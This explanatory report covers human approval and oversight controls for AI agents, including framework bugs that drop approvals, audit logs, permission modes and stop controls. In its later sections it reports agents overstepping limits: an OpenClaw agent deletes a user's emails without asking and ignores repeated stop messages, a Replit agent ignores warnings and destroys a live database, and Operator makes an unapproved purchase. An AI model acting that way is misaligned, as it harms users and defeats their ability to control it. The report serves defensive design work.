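The log may not cover the refund itself, because the release notes mention changes to flows and projects but not runs or approval decisions. A shop that has to prove who approved a refund should test whether the log records this, or keep its own record. The Approve branch could write the order number, the amount and the time to a spreadsheet before the refund step. Adding the manager's name would be harder, because none of Human Input's documented settings identifies the reviewer.

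Langflow has a separate log of authorisation decisions, which already existed in version 1.11 and is off by default too. When it is on, Langflow adds a row each time the server decides whether a user may do something, and normally deletes rows after 90 days. The log is mainly for trying out access rules before enforcing them. On a server without the roles plugin, it would mostly list permissions granted, but that could still help show who was active at a given time.

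### Sign-in and the names in the log

A log of who changed what is useful only if people have separate accounts. With automatic sign-in, everyone who opened the editor acted as the same administrator, so every change would have appeared under one name. Automatic sign-in was also a security problem, since anyone who could reach the server had full control of it.

Version 1.13 turned automatic sign-in off by default in Langflow's official packages and Docker images, so the operator now has to set an administrator password before the server will start. If an older configuration explicitly turns automatic sign-in on, that setting still applies after the upgrade. Turning it off doesn't cancel existing sessions or API keys, so an operator who wants to revoke the old keys has to delete them separately.

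If a clerk used the shared key to edit settle_order, the audit log would presumably still name the developer. Langflow can also check keys against a single value in the server's settings, and then every request uses the same key and has administrator rights. This suits an automated system with one owner, but reviewers can then learn almost nothing from an audit log about who made a request.

### What operators did before

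Langflow's main oversight features all arrived within about six months, and operators had some substitute for most of them.

| Date in 2026 | Version | New control | Earlier substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April | 1.9 | Policies component (beta) | Rules in the agent's instructions, or checks in custom code |
| 13 April | 1.9 | Saved versions of a flow, which users can restore | Exported copies of the flow |
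| 9 June | 1.10 | A lock that lets only administrators change MCP connections | Giving fewer people accounts |
| 22 July | 1.11 | Human Input and tool approval | Two separate flows with a person in between |
| 1 September | 1.12 | Export of run data to general monitoring systems | A tracing service such as Langfuse |
| 22 October | 1.13 | Audit log | Flow files in Git, with a history of changes |
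| 22 October | 1.13 | Required sign-in by default | Turning off automatic sign-in by hand |

Most of the substitutes depended on everyone cooperating. Git, for example, records who changed a file, but not what a colleague changes directly in Langflow's editor. Rules in an agent's instructions are weaker still, because the model may not follow them.

Operators could also add an outside permission service through custom components. In the tutorial *Secure a Langflow app with Permit.io*, the operator has to run a separate program that makes the decisions, install components that Langflow doesn't include, and patch two of them before the flows can allow anything. The ready-made package requires Langflow 1.1.4, a much older version. Such a service applies rules about who may do what, so it can refuse a clerk's request. A shop that wanted a manager to review each refund would still have had to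 build that step.

The simplest substitute for an approval step was to divide the work between two flows. The first reads the complaint and adds a proposed refund to a spreadsheet. When a manager marks the row as approved, the second flow starts and issues the refund. The developer has to pass the order number and amount between the flows, which a checkpoint now does automatically. The method is still useful when a chat assistant calls the first flow, because that flow can immediately return a message that the refund is waiting for approval, and the call doesn't have to stay open until the manager decides. If the spreadsheet has a version history, the shop can also see who approved the row.

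## Do approvals take effect? A test of models, frameworks and n8n workflows

An approval step is useful only if the reviewer's answer changes what the software does next. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*. They put agents in the same situation twice, approved the proposed action in one run and rejected it in the other, and then checked the business records and outgoing requests. The reviewer's answer can fail to take effect at three points. The model may not request the approved call, the agent framework may not make the call after the pause, or the workflow may lead to the same step whichever button the reviewer presses. All the failures in this section were accidents of design or programming, not the result of attacks.

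### The two requirements

Deng and colleagues call their first requirement refusal safety. Once a person has rejected an action, it must not happen, even temporarily. The lamp shop's software would fail this requirement if it issued a rejected refund, even if it reversed the refund a minute later.

The second requirement is bounded authorization completeness. The software must finish every approved action within a set limit, as long as the approval still stands, the action is still possible and any conditions still hold. In symbols:

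$$F = \prod_{a \in E} c(a)$$

Here $E$ is the set of approved actions that meet the conditions above. For each action $a$ in that set, $c(a)$ is 1 if the business records show that the action was completed within the limit, and 0 otherwise. $F$ is the product of these values, so it is 1 only if every eligible action was completed within the limit. If a customer approves cancelling two orders and the agent cancels only one, $F = 1 \times 0 = 0$.

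An agent can easily meet either requirement alone. The researchers scored two baseline agents on 100 cases. One never acted, so it prevented all 100 rejected actions but completed none of the approved ones. The other always acted, so it completed all 100 approved actions but also carried out all 100 rejected ones. Many real decisions involve both requirements at once. For example, if a customer agrees to cancel one order but refuses to cancel another, the agent should cancel only the first.

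### Models: no rejected actions, a few forgotten approvals

The cases for the models came from the retail part of τ-bench, a simulated online shop with customers, orders and working tools. Deng and colleagues wrote 100 approval situations for it, involving 50 customers. In some, the customer's answer comes just before the action. In others, the consent must still apply after further conversation, covers only some of the items in an order, or replaces an earlier answer. Each model had 10 or 18 turns to finish, depending on the case. The researchers scored each case from the shop's records and ignored the model's account of what it had done.

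| Model | Approved cases completed | Rejected actions carried out | Larger run, approvals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 1,056 of 1,100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 1,094 of 1,100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 1,082 of 1,100 |

None of the models carried out a rejected action. With 100 rejections per model, each model's true failure rate could still be as high as 3.7%. The models also didn't carry out any of a further 72 rejected actions when the researchers added pressure, such as an urgent delivery or broad consent given earlier in the conversation.

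The models completed 293 of the 300 approved cases. In most of the other seven, the model asked the customer for approval again. For example, GPT-6.1-Sol cancelled one order, then asked for a second confirmation for another order the customer had already agreed to cancel. In another case, it confused the address in the customer's profile with the address on an order. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost track of one approved exchange after the conversation moved on.

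One of the seven was arguably right to stop, because GPT-6.1-Sol had found a price difference in an exchange and was seeking the customer's acceptance first. Deng and colleagues count this as unfinished work but distinguish it from a plain omission. A clerk who is still at the screen can answer an unnecessary second question in a few seconds, but if a manager has approved a refund by phone and gone home, the customer waits until somebody notices the question.

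In the larger run, which used only approvals and tried five versions of the instructions, the models completed 3,232 of 3,300 cases (97.9%), almost the same share as before. They completed 1,458 of 1,500 with the original instructions, and all 450 with a version that included a running list of what the customer had approved and what was already complete.

The list of unfinished work looks promising, but Deng and colleagues tried the extra versions on only 30 of the 100 tasks, and those 30 left little room for improvement. On these tasks, GPT-6.1-Sol went from 142 to 150 completions out of 150 when the prompt restated the exact action. That gain came from only three tasks and could easily be chance (p = 0.25), and Claude Haiku 5.5 did no better with the restatement. The researchers treat the comparison as exploratory. But the list is easy to add, so a developer might reasonably try it without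 waiting for stronger evidence.

### Frameworks: approvals lost after the pause

A framework can drop a call even when the model requested the right one. To find such cases, the researchers used the same proposed calls, reviewer's answers and business data throughout, and varied how each framework received the answers and resumed the run.

#### Google ADK

In three of the retail tasks, an agent built with Google ADK proposed two cancellations on parallel branches, each needing its own confirmation. When the two approvals went back one after the other, or in separate replies, ADK cancelled both orders. When they went back in a combined reply, ADK cancelled only one. This happened in all three tasks with all three models, even though both approvals had reached the system and the model's requests were correct.

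According to Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools*, each answer should contain the ID of the request it belongs to, so ADK should be able to distinguish two approvals. Google also labels the feature experimental and warns of known limitations. Three tasks is a very small sample, but a fault that appears every time under the same conditions doesn't require many tests. Developers on version 2.14.0, which the researchers used, can avoid the fault by returning the approvals separately.

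#### CrewAI

CrewAI lost approvals on a larger scale. In a CrewAI flow, two branches can run side by side and meet at a join, which waits for both before the flow continues. A router picks the next step. Deng and colleagues paused flows with joins and routers for approval, then resumed them. Version 1.15.37 still had the approval, the business data and the finished branch's output, but no longer had the approved step on its list of work. In 336 of 672 approved runs, the step never ran. All 672 rejected runs stopped correctly.

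The researchers then repaired a copy of CrewAI's source code so that, after a pause, it restored the join's records and handled the remaining branches and routers. The repaired copy completed all 672 approved runs. They made the changes together, so it isn't known whether each was necessary, but the fault is clearly in the code that resumes a run.

CrewAI failed in exactly half of the 672 runs, which repeat 42 proposed actions for 20 customers. This suggests that the arrangement of the flow decided the outcome, so the result doesn't show that CrewAI loses half of all approvals. The problem may never occur in a simple flow and may occur every time in a flow with the wrong combination of branches.

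A manager would have trouble noticing this failure. If the lamp shop ran its refunds this way, a manager who looked up order 4182 would find an approval on record and reasonably assume that the customer had received the money.

#### Agno

The main problem with Agno, another agent framework, was that it carried out approved actions after the approval had stopped being valid. Suppose an account holds 1,000 dollars, and the customer approves a transfer of 400 provided at least 500 stays in the account. While the agent is paused, another authorised payment of 300 goes through. The transfer would now leave only 300, so the customer's approval no longer covers it. In the researchers' version of this case, Agno 3.1.12 made the transfer anyway in all four approved runs with each model.

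Two of the three models required changes to the set-up, so the counts are better evidence that the fault exists than that the models behave alike.

The remedy is to check the condition again at the moment of the transfer. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) compares several ways for an agent's software to do this in a database. The software can read the balance, test it and then write the transfer, but another payment may settle between the test and the write. It's safer to make the condition part of the write, so that the database changes the balance only if enough money will remain. A third option is to refuse the write if the record has changed at all since the agent read it, which is also safe but could block a harmless transfer because somebody had corrected the customer's phone number.

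Agno also mishandled customers who changed their minds. In another four runs per model, the customer approved one transfer, then wrote a message withdrawing that approval and approving a different transfer. Agno executed the first transfer before it processed the message. The message was in the conversation, but the old approval was still attached to the waiting tool call.

Agno's *Confirmation Required with Multiple Tools* shows how an application can confirm some of an agent's calls and cancel others in the same run. A developer could use this to turn a message such as "don't send it after all" into a cancellation before the run resumes. A chat box beside an Approve button makes such messages likely, so handling them seems worthwhile.

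Results varied more when the agent handed approved work to a specialist agent. Claude Haiku 5.5 left some of that work undone in seven runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in one and GPT-6.1-Sol in none.

#### Frameworks that passed

The researchers also replayed saved proposals in LangGraph and in the OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building agents. Proposals from GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each passed in all 36 runs across the two frameworks. Claude Haiku 5.5's proposals passed in all 18 valid runs per framework, and in 12 more per framework that continued from a pause. Mastra, a framework that pauses inside a step, passed a pilot test with deletions, emails and payments.

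OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that the SDK ties an approval to the ID of one call unless the developer chooses to approve future calls as well. A program can save the paused run, load it later in a different process and continue. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the saved run in case the developer changes the agent while an approval is waiting. Without one, the new version might try to resume a run that the old version saved in a different form.

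These replays were small and didn't cover every kind of flow, but they are good evidence that pausing an agent doesn't have to mean losing approvals.

### Workflows: what happens after Reject

Public n8n workflows seldom contain an approval step. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) studied 6,003 that use a language model and found human approval gates "relatively uncommon". Similarly, Deng and colleagues found that 267 of 5,606 public n8n workflows (about 5%) contained a built-in waiting step, and 221 had both a waiting step and AI components.

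Many workflows don't need an approval branch. Text generation was the main task in 31% of the workflows that Tang and colleagues studied, and information extraction in another 18%. Workflows can also leave the decision to a person in simpler ways. One example from the study checks a Gmail account every 15 minutes, writes replies to new messages and saves them as drafts. A person has to open and send each draft, so there is no approval branch that could be set up incorrectly.

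For their own test, Deng and colleagues picked 100 workflows with approval paths they could interpret. They ran the steps after the decision in n8n 2.43.5 and intercepted all requests to outside services, so that no real customer received an email. Of the 100 workflows, 33 didn't finish, two failed the check that Approve leads to the action, and six didn't allow a fair comparison. In the remaining 59, Reject prevented the action in 55 and failed to prevent it in four (6.8%).

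| Workflow | What it did after Reject | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5152 | Sent a response to a customer | No step tests the answer |
| 5312 | Put a video in the queue for creation | No step tests the answer |
| 8318 | Published a post on social media | No step tests the answer |
| 11526 | Recorded the item as approved | The rejection branch writes the wrong status |

In the first three, the workflow waits for the reviewer's answer and then continues, whatever the answer is. Not answering might therefore have been a better way to keep the social media post offline than rejecting it.

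The missing step is one that reads the answer and chooses a branch. Sarvia's *Production AI Playbook* gives n8n users a practice template in which one branch lets approved customer replies proceed and another flags declined ones.

The mistake is easy to make in ordinary code too. Google illustrates ADK's confirmations with a tool for requesting time off. The manager's response contains a yes-or-no field and a number of approved days, but the Python, Go and Java versions read only the number. If a manager refused but left the number at five, the tool would apparently grant five days. The TypeScript version checks the yes-or-no field first.

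#### Workflow 11526, node by node

Workflow 11526 does test the answer, which makes its fault harder to spot. For comparison, a sound approval template in n8n's public library first stores a request as "Pending" and emails the approver. It waits for a click, tests the answer in an If node, and writes the new status back to the record. In 11526, a rejection takes this course:

1. The workflow pauses at a waiting node.
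2. The reviewer selects Reject, and the workflow resumes.
3. A branching node reads the answer and correctly picks the rejection branch.
4. A node on that branch writes the status, but the text in it is "Approved".

Perhaps the workflow's creator copied the node from the approval branch and forgot to change the text. The workflow looks right on the canvas because it has a human step, a test and two branches. A reviewer would have to open the last node to find the error.

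The consequences depend on what uses the record. In the arrangement with two flows and a spreadsheet, the second flow pays any refund whose row has the status "Approved". If that status came from a workflow like 11526, the second flow would pay every refund the manager had rejected.

Deng and colleagues represent the two outcomes as a pair, with 1 if the protected action happens and 0 if it doesn't. Workflow 11526 scored [1,1] because it recorded an approval after both Approve and Reject. When they changed "Approved" to "Pending" on the rejection branch, the score became [1,0]. For actual use, "Rejected" would probably be better, because someone might think a pending item still needs a decision.

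n8n's newer option, which attaches the review to one of an agent's tools, avoids the missing test because n8n itself cancels a denied call. It leaves a different job for the builder. n8n instructs builders to tell the agent, in its system prompt, which tools need approval and how to respond to a refusal. Otherwise the agent may not handle the refusal sensibly, for example by telling the user about it or suggesting an alternative.

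The 6.8% is a poor guide to how often approvals fail in use. With 59 workflows, the 95% interval runs from 2.7% to 16.2%, and the researchers chose workflows with approval paths they could interpret. Companies may also change a public template after installing it, which could fix a fault or introduce one. The retail cases have a similar limitation, because the researchers chose them for their risk of failure.

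### Testing both answers

The study did not include Langflow, so teams that use it have to run their own test. Langflow's Human Input component gives each decision its own branch, which makes it harder to build a flow like 8318 by accident. The component doesn't prevent the error in 11526, because the builder still decides what the Reject branch does.

The shop could connect its refund flow to a test account at the payments company and run the same order twice, once with Approve and once with Reject. It should then check the payments company's records, because the flow's final message may be wrong. If the flow can have two approvals waiting at once, the tester should try answering them separately and together. The tester could also change the order while an approval is waiting, and then approve it.

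When a result is wrong, the trace helps locate the fault. If the model never requested an approved refund, the developer should start with the prompt and the information the model received. If the model requested it but the framework never made the call, the fault is probably in how the framework pauses and resumes. A refund after Reject points to the flow's branches or the contents of their steps.

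A program can look for some of these faults before anyone runs the workflow. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reads workflows built with LangGraph, CrewAI, Google ADK or Microsoft's AutoGen. The program's simplest check for human review passes if the workflow has a human step anywhere.

A stricter check starts from a list of sensitive tools. Agentproof removes all the human steps from a copy of the graph and follows every remaining connection from the start. If it can still reach a sensitive tool, some path leads there without review. In the lamp shop, this check would find a branch that sends refunds under 50 dollars straight to the payment step. The shop might have intended that branch, but somebody would have to confirm that.

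The program processes graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. The evidence that it's useful in practice is weaker. Xavier and colleagues tried it on 18 workflows they had built themselves, and 55% broke a rule requiring a human step. They present this as a test of the tool, and it doesn't measure how common such gaps are.

Neither check would have caught the faults in the four n8n workflows, even if Agentproof could read n8n files. All four have a human step before the action. If Agentproof removed the waiting step from workflow 8318, no path would lead to the social media post, so the workflow would pass the stricter check. In workflow 11526, the fault is a word inside a node, and the graph that Agentproof analyses doesn't include the text inside nodes.

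Deng and colleagues therefore include a narrower check in their own toolkit. It searches the rejection paths of n8n workflows for answers that no step tests and for fixed text that marks an item as approved. This check closely fits the four known failures, but it might miss a different mistake, such as a Reject branch that calls the wrong sub-workflow. Running the workflow once with an approval and once with a rejection remains the better test.

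### Making the action depend on the approval

In most of these systems, the software that performs an action already holds the credential for it, and the approval is a separate event that should happen first. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the credential to a small program, the commit adapter, which acts only after it finds a valid approval. The agent never holds the credential. The design records each decision in an append-only list, along with the evidence the reviewer saw.

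Before the adapter acts, it checks four conditions:

1. The run passed through the approval step that its particular path requires.
2. The decision belongs to the same version of the approval policy, and the same state of the list, that the system fixed when the run began.
3. The action uses exactly the content that the reviewer approved, including any edits the reviewer made.
4. If the system reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule, the reuse or the rule passes its own checks.

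With this design, a missing test in the workflow should do much less harm. Workflow 8318 could still have continued after Reject, but the adapter would have found no valid approval and blocked publication. In workflow 11526, the adapter would have intervened only if the developer had treated a change of status as an action that needs protection, which few people would do for a spreadsheet cell.

The design could also prevent the lamp shop's double refund. If a service doesn't respond, the adapter tries again with an identifier derived from the approval record. A payments company that supports such identifiers can recognise the second request as a repeat and pay only once. If it doesn't support them, the refund could still be paid twice.

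The evidence for guarded commits so far comes from reconstructed records. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 traces from code review, translation and writing assistance, and checked that their validator rejected artificial plans with missing or misplaced approval steps. They didn't compare the design with a working approval system.

It would also take some rebuilding. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor usually run terminal commands with access to the user's own credentials, so an agent could bypass the adapter. In Langflow, the shop would have to move the refund token from the flow to a separate service.

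The adapter doesn't stop outside data, such as a bank balance, from changing, so the condition in the Agno example would still need its own check at the moment of the transfer. It also can't recover an approved action that the framework has dropped, as CrewAI did, because it can only check requests that reach it.

To find lost approvals, the shop needs to run the comparison in the other direction. Once a day, a simple program could list every approved refund for which the payments company has no matching payment, and send the list to the manager. A person should handle any retries, since a refund missing from the payments may only be slow.

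## Consumer assistants with connected accounts: ChatGPT with Zapier, and an inbox deleted by OpenClaw

A shop with a developer can compare its approvals with its payments once a day. Someone who connects ChatGPT to a personal email account usually can't run a similar check, so they depend on the product's confirmation prompts before it acts and on being able to stop it once it has started.

### The Zapier plug-in of 2023

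OpenAI opened ChatGPT to plug-ins in March 2023, and Zapier made one of the first. Zapier already linked more than 5,000 services, so with one plug-in people could type a request in ChatGPT and get a draft in Gmail or a new row in a spreadsheet.

Users decided beforehand which actions the model could take, such as creating a Gmail draft, and how each action's fields would be filled. According to Zapier's *Create AI actions within an AI app*, they could enter a fixed value for a field or let the model guess it from the request. If a user fixed the recipient, the message could go only to that address, whatever the model wrote.

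Users confirmed actions in Zapier rather than in the chat. In an example from the publisher Packt, a user asks ChatGPT to draft an email telling Joe Bloggs that a report is ready. ChatGPT replies with a link to a second browser window, which has an Edit button and a Run button. The window was a nuisance, but unlike a question in the chat, it showed the data that the software was about to send, so the user didn't have to trust the model's description of it.

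Some users soon wanted to get rid of the preview, since it interrupted every small update to a customer record. Zapier showed it by default, but some AI applications let the user skip it. In GPTs, the custom versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI introduced in late 2023, Zapier showed a preview only if the builder had ticked a box. ChatGPT also had its own confirmation prompt, which Zapier's box didn't control, so people who had left the box empty still got a prompt and looked in Zapier's settings for a way to turn it off.

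The plug-in lasted about a year. Zapier told users that they could not start new conversations with it from 19 March 2024, and that existing ones would stop working on 9 April. Zapier has stopped developing AI Actions, the feature behind the plug-in, and now connects to ChatGPT through an MCP server.

### Who asks now

On a Plus or Pro plan, the user adds Zapier's server to ChatGPT as a personal plug-in. In a company workspace, an administrator can install it for everyone. From then on, OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* explains, ChatGPT asks for confirmation "based on app permissions and the action's context". OpenAI describes these permission levels in its help pages:

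| Setting | What ChatGPT does |
|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks before it reads the app's information or changes anything |
| Allow read actions | Reads without asking, but asks before changes |
| Allow low-risk actions | Approves low-risk actions itself, and may ask about riskier ones or refuse them |
| Allow all actions | May carry out any supported action without a further question |

"Allow low-risk actions" applies unless the user or an administrator has chosen another setting. OpenAI counts emails, deletions and purchases among the risky actions, but says only that sensitive actions "may require approval or be denied". A user who wants to see every email before it is sent should therefore choose one of the first two settings. The last setting is available only for some apps and accounts, and OpenAI warns that it carries elevated risk.

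The confirmation has thus moved from the connected service to the chat application, and the makers of connectors now have to explain this to their customers. The task manager Todoist has a help entry for people who are tired of approving every change. It explains that the prompt comes from ChatGPT and that Todoist can't turn it off.

For most people this is an improvement, because they have one place to look and a carelessly built connector can't leave out the question. But if a Zapier tool starts a longer workflow, ChatGPT has to judge the risk from only the tool's description and the arguments, much as the clerk's assistant did with settle_order. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* warns administrators who test custom connectors about misleading interfaces that encourage unsafe actions and model errors that destroy data.

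The confirmation prompt also has to appear on every device. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Android ChatGPT blocks Apps SDK widget app destructive tool before MCP*, the developer of a mapping app reports that ChatGPT showed the confirmation box on the web and on iPhones, but on Android it blocked the deletion without showing the box, before the request reached the developer's server. Blocking is the right response when the box doesn't appear, even though it annoys users, because going ahead could delete maps without their confirmation.

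No prompt in ChatGPT covers what happens after the chat ends. Zapier advertises that ChatGPT can turn a repeated task into a Zap, an automated workflow that keeps running after the user closes the tab. If someone approves a Zap that emails every new customer, it could send hundreds of emails without further approval. The Zap runs on Zapier's servers, so the user has to switch it off there. The builder can add a review with a separate Zapier connector called Human in the Loop, but somebody has to think of it when building the Zap.

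Records are better than they were in 2023, at least for organisations. Zapier promises its business customers a history in which every action can be attributed and exported, and OpenAI logs all app calls on a compliance platform for enterprise customers.

### Dots

Dots are OpenAI's always-on agents, which can start work without being asked. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month on 2 December, after limiting them to a $100 plan. A dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts its owner has connected.

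Some owners may have connected more than they remember. A dot uses the plug-ins already in its owner's ChatGPT account, so Zapier tells customers that connecting ChatGPT covers the dot too. If someone added Zapier in the spring to fill in a spreadsheet, a dot they create now may have the same access, so they should review the list of enabled actions first.

Purchases have the clearest approval rule. *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (Bonk, 2026) reported in November that ChatGPT Wallet lets OpenAI's agents pay with a saved card. According to *dots* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of the December announcement, the owner approves each Wallet purchase separately, and Wallet is open to Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States. A dot also needs approval to log in to a website with a saved password. Anyone whose card is already on file at an online shop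 may want to test whether an order placed there, outside Wallet, also requires approval.

Whether a dot asks before sending an email depends more on the owner's choices. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that owners give dots goals and define what the dots can do on their own. It also describes Custom Rules, where owners set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that the price of a recently bought television has dropped by $300, reads the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request "once you approve". That example doesn't show whether a dot would ask before sending a routine reply to a colleague. A cautious owner could find out by having the dot write to the owner's own second address.

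An agent may not ask for confirmation even when its developer says it will. AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?* reports that Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, spent $31 on a dozen eggs, although OpenAI said that the agent asks before making purchases or sending emails. OpenAI lists confirmations for high-impact actions among the safeguards for its later ChatGPT agent, but says that these safeguards don't remove all risk and advises against requests as broad as "Check my email and handle everything".

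### How an OpenClaw agent deleted Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, who led alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, had been more careful than that. In February 2026 she described on X what happened when she gave OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent, access to her inbox. OpenClaw runs on the user's computer, in her case a Mac mini, and takes instructions through messaging apps.

By her account, the events went like this:

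1. For some weeks, Yue tried the agent on a small test inbox. It suggested what to delete and waited for her answer.
2. She then pointed it at her real inbox, with the instruction to suggest what it would archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to.
3. The real inbox was far larger. The conversation grew too long, and the software shortened it.
4. The agent began to delete emails without asking.
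5. Yue wrote to it from her phone, telling it to stop, several times. It carried on.
6. She ran to the Mac mini and killed the agent's processes there, which ended it.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and each email an agent opens uses up some of that space. When a conversation nears the limit, software such as OpenClaw has a model summarise the older part and replaces the original with the summary. Programmers call this compaction. Yue concluded that her instruction had been lost during compaction, so the model continued with something like "clean up the inbox" without the condition she had attached.

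Yue's explanation fits the facts, particularly the weeks when the agent behaved well with an inbox too small to trigger compaction, but proving it would require the text of the summary. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it replied that it did and had violated it. That reply is poor evidence that the rule was still in its context when it was deleting emails, because her question had restated the rule, and a model will readily say it remembers something it has only just read.

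The agent also reported that it had trashed and archived hundreds of messages. If so, much of the damage was probably reversible, since Gmail, for example, keeps trashed messages for 30 days. Yue called it a rookie mistake, though it was a fairly natural one, because she had tested the task but not at full scale.

### A rule in the conversation and a rule in the software

Yue's instruction was only text, so it worked only if it was still in the conversation when the model chose its next action and the model then followed it. Compaction removed it from the conversation, but a model can also fail to follow an instruction that is still there. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) describes a Replit coding agent that ignored eleven warnings in capital letters during a freeze on changes in July 2025, and its user lost a live database.

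A rule in the software still applies if the model loses the instruction to ask for approval. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user can choose Manual mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the program then waits for the user's approval before most file edits, terminal commands and network requests. The setting isn't part of the conversation, so a bad summary can't delete it.

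Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. *Where the check lives* (2026), a blog post on agents' safeguards, applies this principle and argues that the checker therefore can't be the party requesting access. Relying on an instruction to an agent breaks the principle, because the model that tries to delete the email also has to apply the rule.

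Google's permissions could have enforced Yue's rule. The agent needed only read access to make suggestions, and with a read-only token, any request to delete would have failed, whatever led the model to make it. After Yue approved a list, a small separate program could have moved exactly those messages to the trash. Google also offers a middle level of permission that lets software change and trash messages but not permanently erase them.

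A read-only token fails in fewer ways than a written instruction, but enforcement can still fail. The software can lose an approval after a pause, as some frameworks did in Deng and colleagues' tests. An agent that can run any command on its owner's computer may also find another way to the mailbox, such as a browser in which the owner is still logged in.

After the incident, the agent wrote the rule into its memory file, where OpenClaw keeps notes for later conversations. The rule is now more likely to survive the next compaction, but it is still text that the model can fail to follow.

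### What a working stop control needs

Yue was watching and responded as soon as she noticed the problem, but her messages failed because they were handled as ordinary chat. A chat message to a busy agent may wait until the current run ends, or the model may read it and continue anyway. A stop command has to go to the program that carries out the tool calls, which can block the next call without input from the model.

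OpenClaw had a stop command, but only certain messages triggered it, and people in a hurry don't look up the right word. Release notes from the days after the incident show that its developers added phrases such as "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", which are close to what Yue had typed. This helps, but a stop button would be better, because no list will contain everything a frightened person might write.

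The control also has to work wherever the person is. According to oaoage, owners can talk to a dot through Slack, by phone or in the car through Apple CarPlay. A driver can't read a list of pending tasks. The dots' new overview screen shows what a dot is watching and working on, and lets its owner delete tasks. OpenAI said in July 2025 that users could interrupt or pause a ChatGPT agent task at any point, or stop it and receive the partial results.

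Even a stop button that works perfectly takes time to reach. Suppose an agent trashes two emails a second. Its owner notices after 20 seconds and takes another five to find the button, and the software halts a second later. By then 52 emails are in the trash. If the owner also needs two minutes to get to the button from another room, the total is nearly 300. If the agent sends the deletions in batches, the button may be useless, because Gmail's programming interface accepts up to 1,000 messages in a single request.

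So the software should also limit how much an agent can do before anyone can react. A cap of 20 deletions a minute would have made Yue's run to the Mac mini much less urgent. After stopping the agent, the owner needs a list of the completed actions to restore the right emails, and that list should come from the program's records rather than the model's output.

If the agent can't be reached, its owner can cancel its access through the mail provider. This works from a phone and doesn't depend on the agent's software. Few people know where the setting is, so it's worth finding before connecting the account. The owner also has to remember every route into the mailbox, because cancelling a dot's direct access would leave a Zap with its own connection running.

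### How people use approvals

If a program reliably asks before each action, the result depends on whether people read the question. The best figures on this come from Claude Code, whose users are mostly programmers.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness, but the post also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

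Anthropic then tested this directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to do coding tasks in an environment built for the purpose. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one of the permission prompts with the text of an obviously dangerous command. Approving it would not have run anything dangerous. Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second model, called the classifier, reviews each action in the user's place.

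华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a Chinese news report on the study, gives the detailed results. The testers stopped the command in 143 cases (13.6%), and auto mode stopped it in 937 (89%). The reported counts give this breakdown:

| | Tester approved | Tester refused |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked the command | 800 | 137 |
| Auto mode allowed the command | 110 | 6 |

Adding the testers' judgement to auto mode would have raised the number of commands stopped by only six, to 943. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

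People whose own files were at risk might have read more carefully than the testers, who had nothing of their own to lose. But data from real use show a similar pattern. Anthropic took sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that allowed this use of their data, and had a model grade the harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a temporary file scored 0, and deleting records from a live database scored 7. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved harm of 7 or more that the user hadn't clearly asked for. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The rates among all sessions, flagged or not, would be much lower.

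In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on most of its paid plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the mode's classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

According to the Chinese report, a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts turned off. By June, about half of the active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Of these users, 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can run other commands.

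Users refused only 3% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they haven't simply given up on judging. A plan, which is also what Yue had asked for, is easier to judge than a single command, and users see it when changing course still takes little work.

### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic had published an earlier study in February, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which followed how habits change with experience. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often. People with about ten sessions broke off 5% of turns, and experienced users about 9%. (A turn here is one stretch of work, from when the model starts until it finishes,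 asks something or is interrupted.)

Anthropic reads this as a change in the kind of oversight. Beginners approve each step and so seldom need to interrupt, while experts let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. That seems a sensible use of attention, because experts know which tasks tend to go badly, and one well-timed correction does more good than 50 unthinking approvals.

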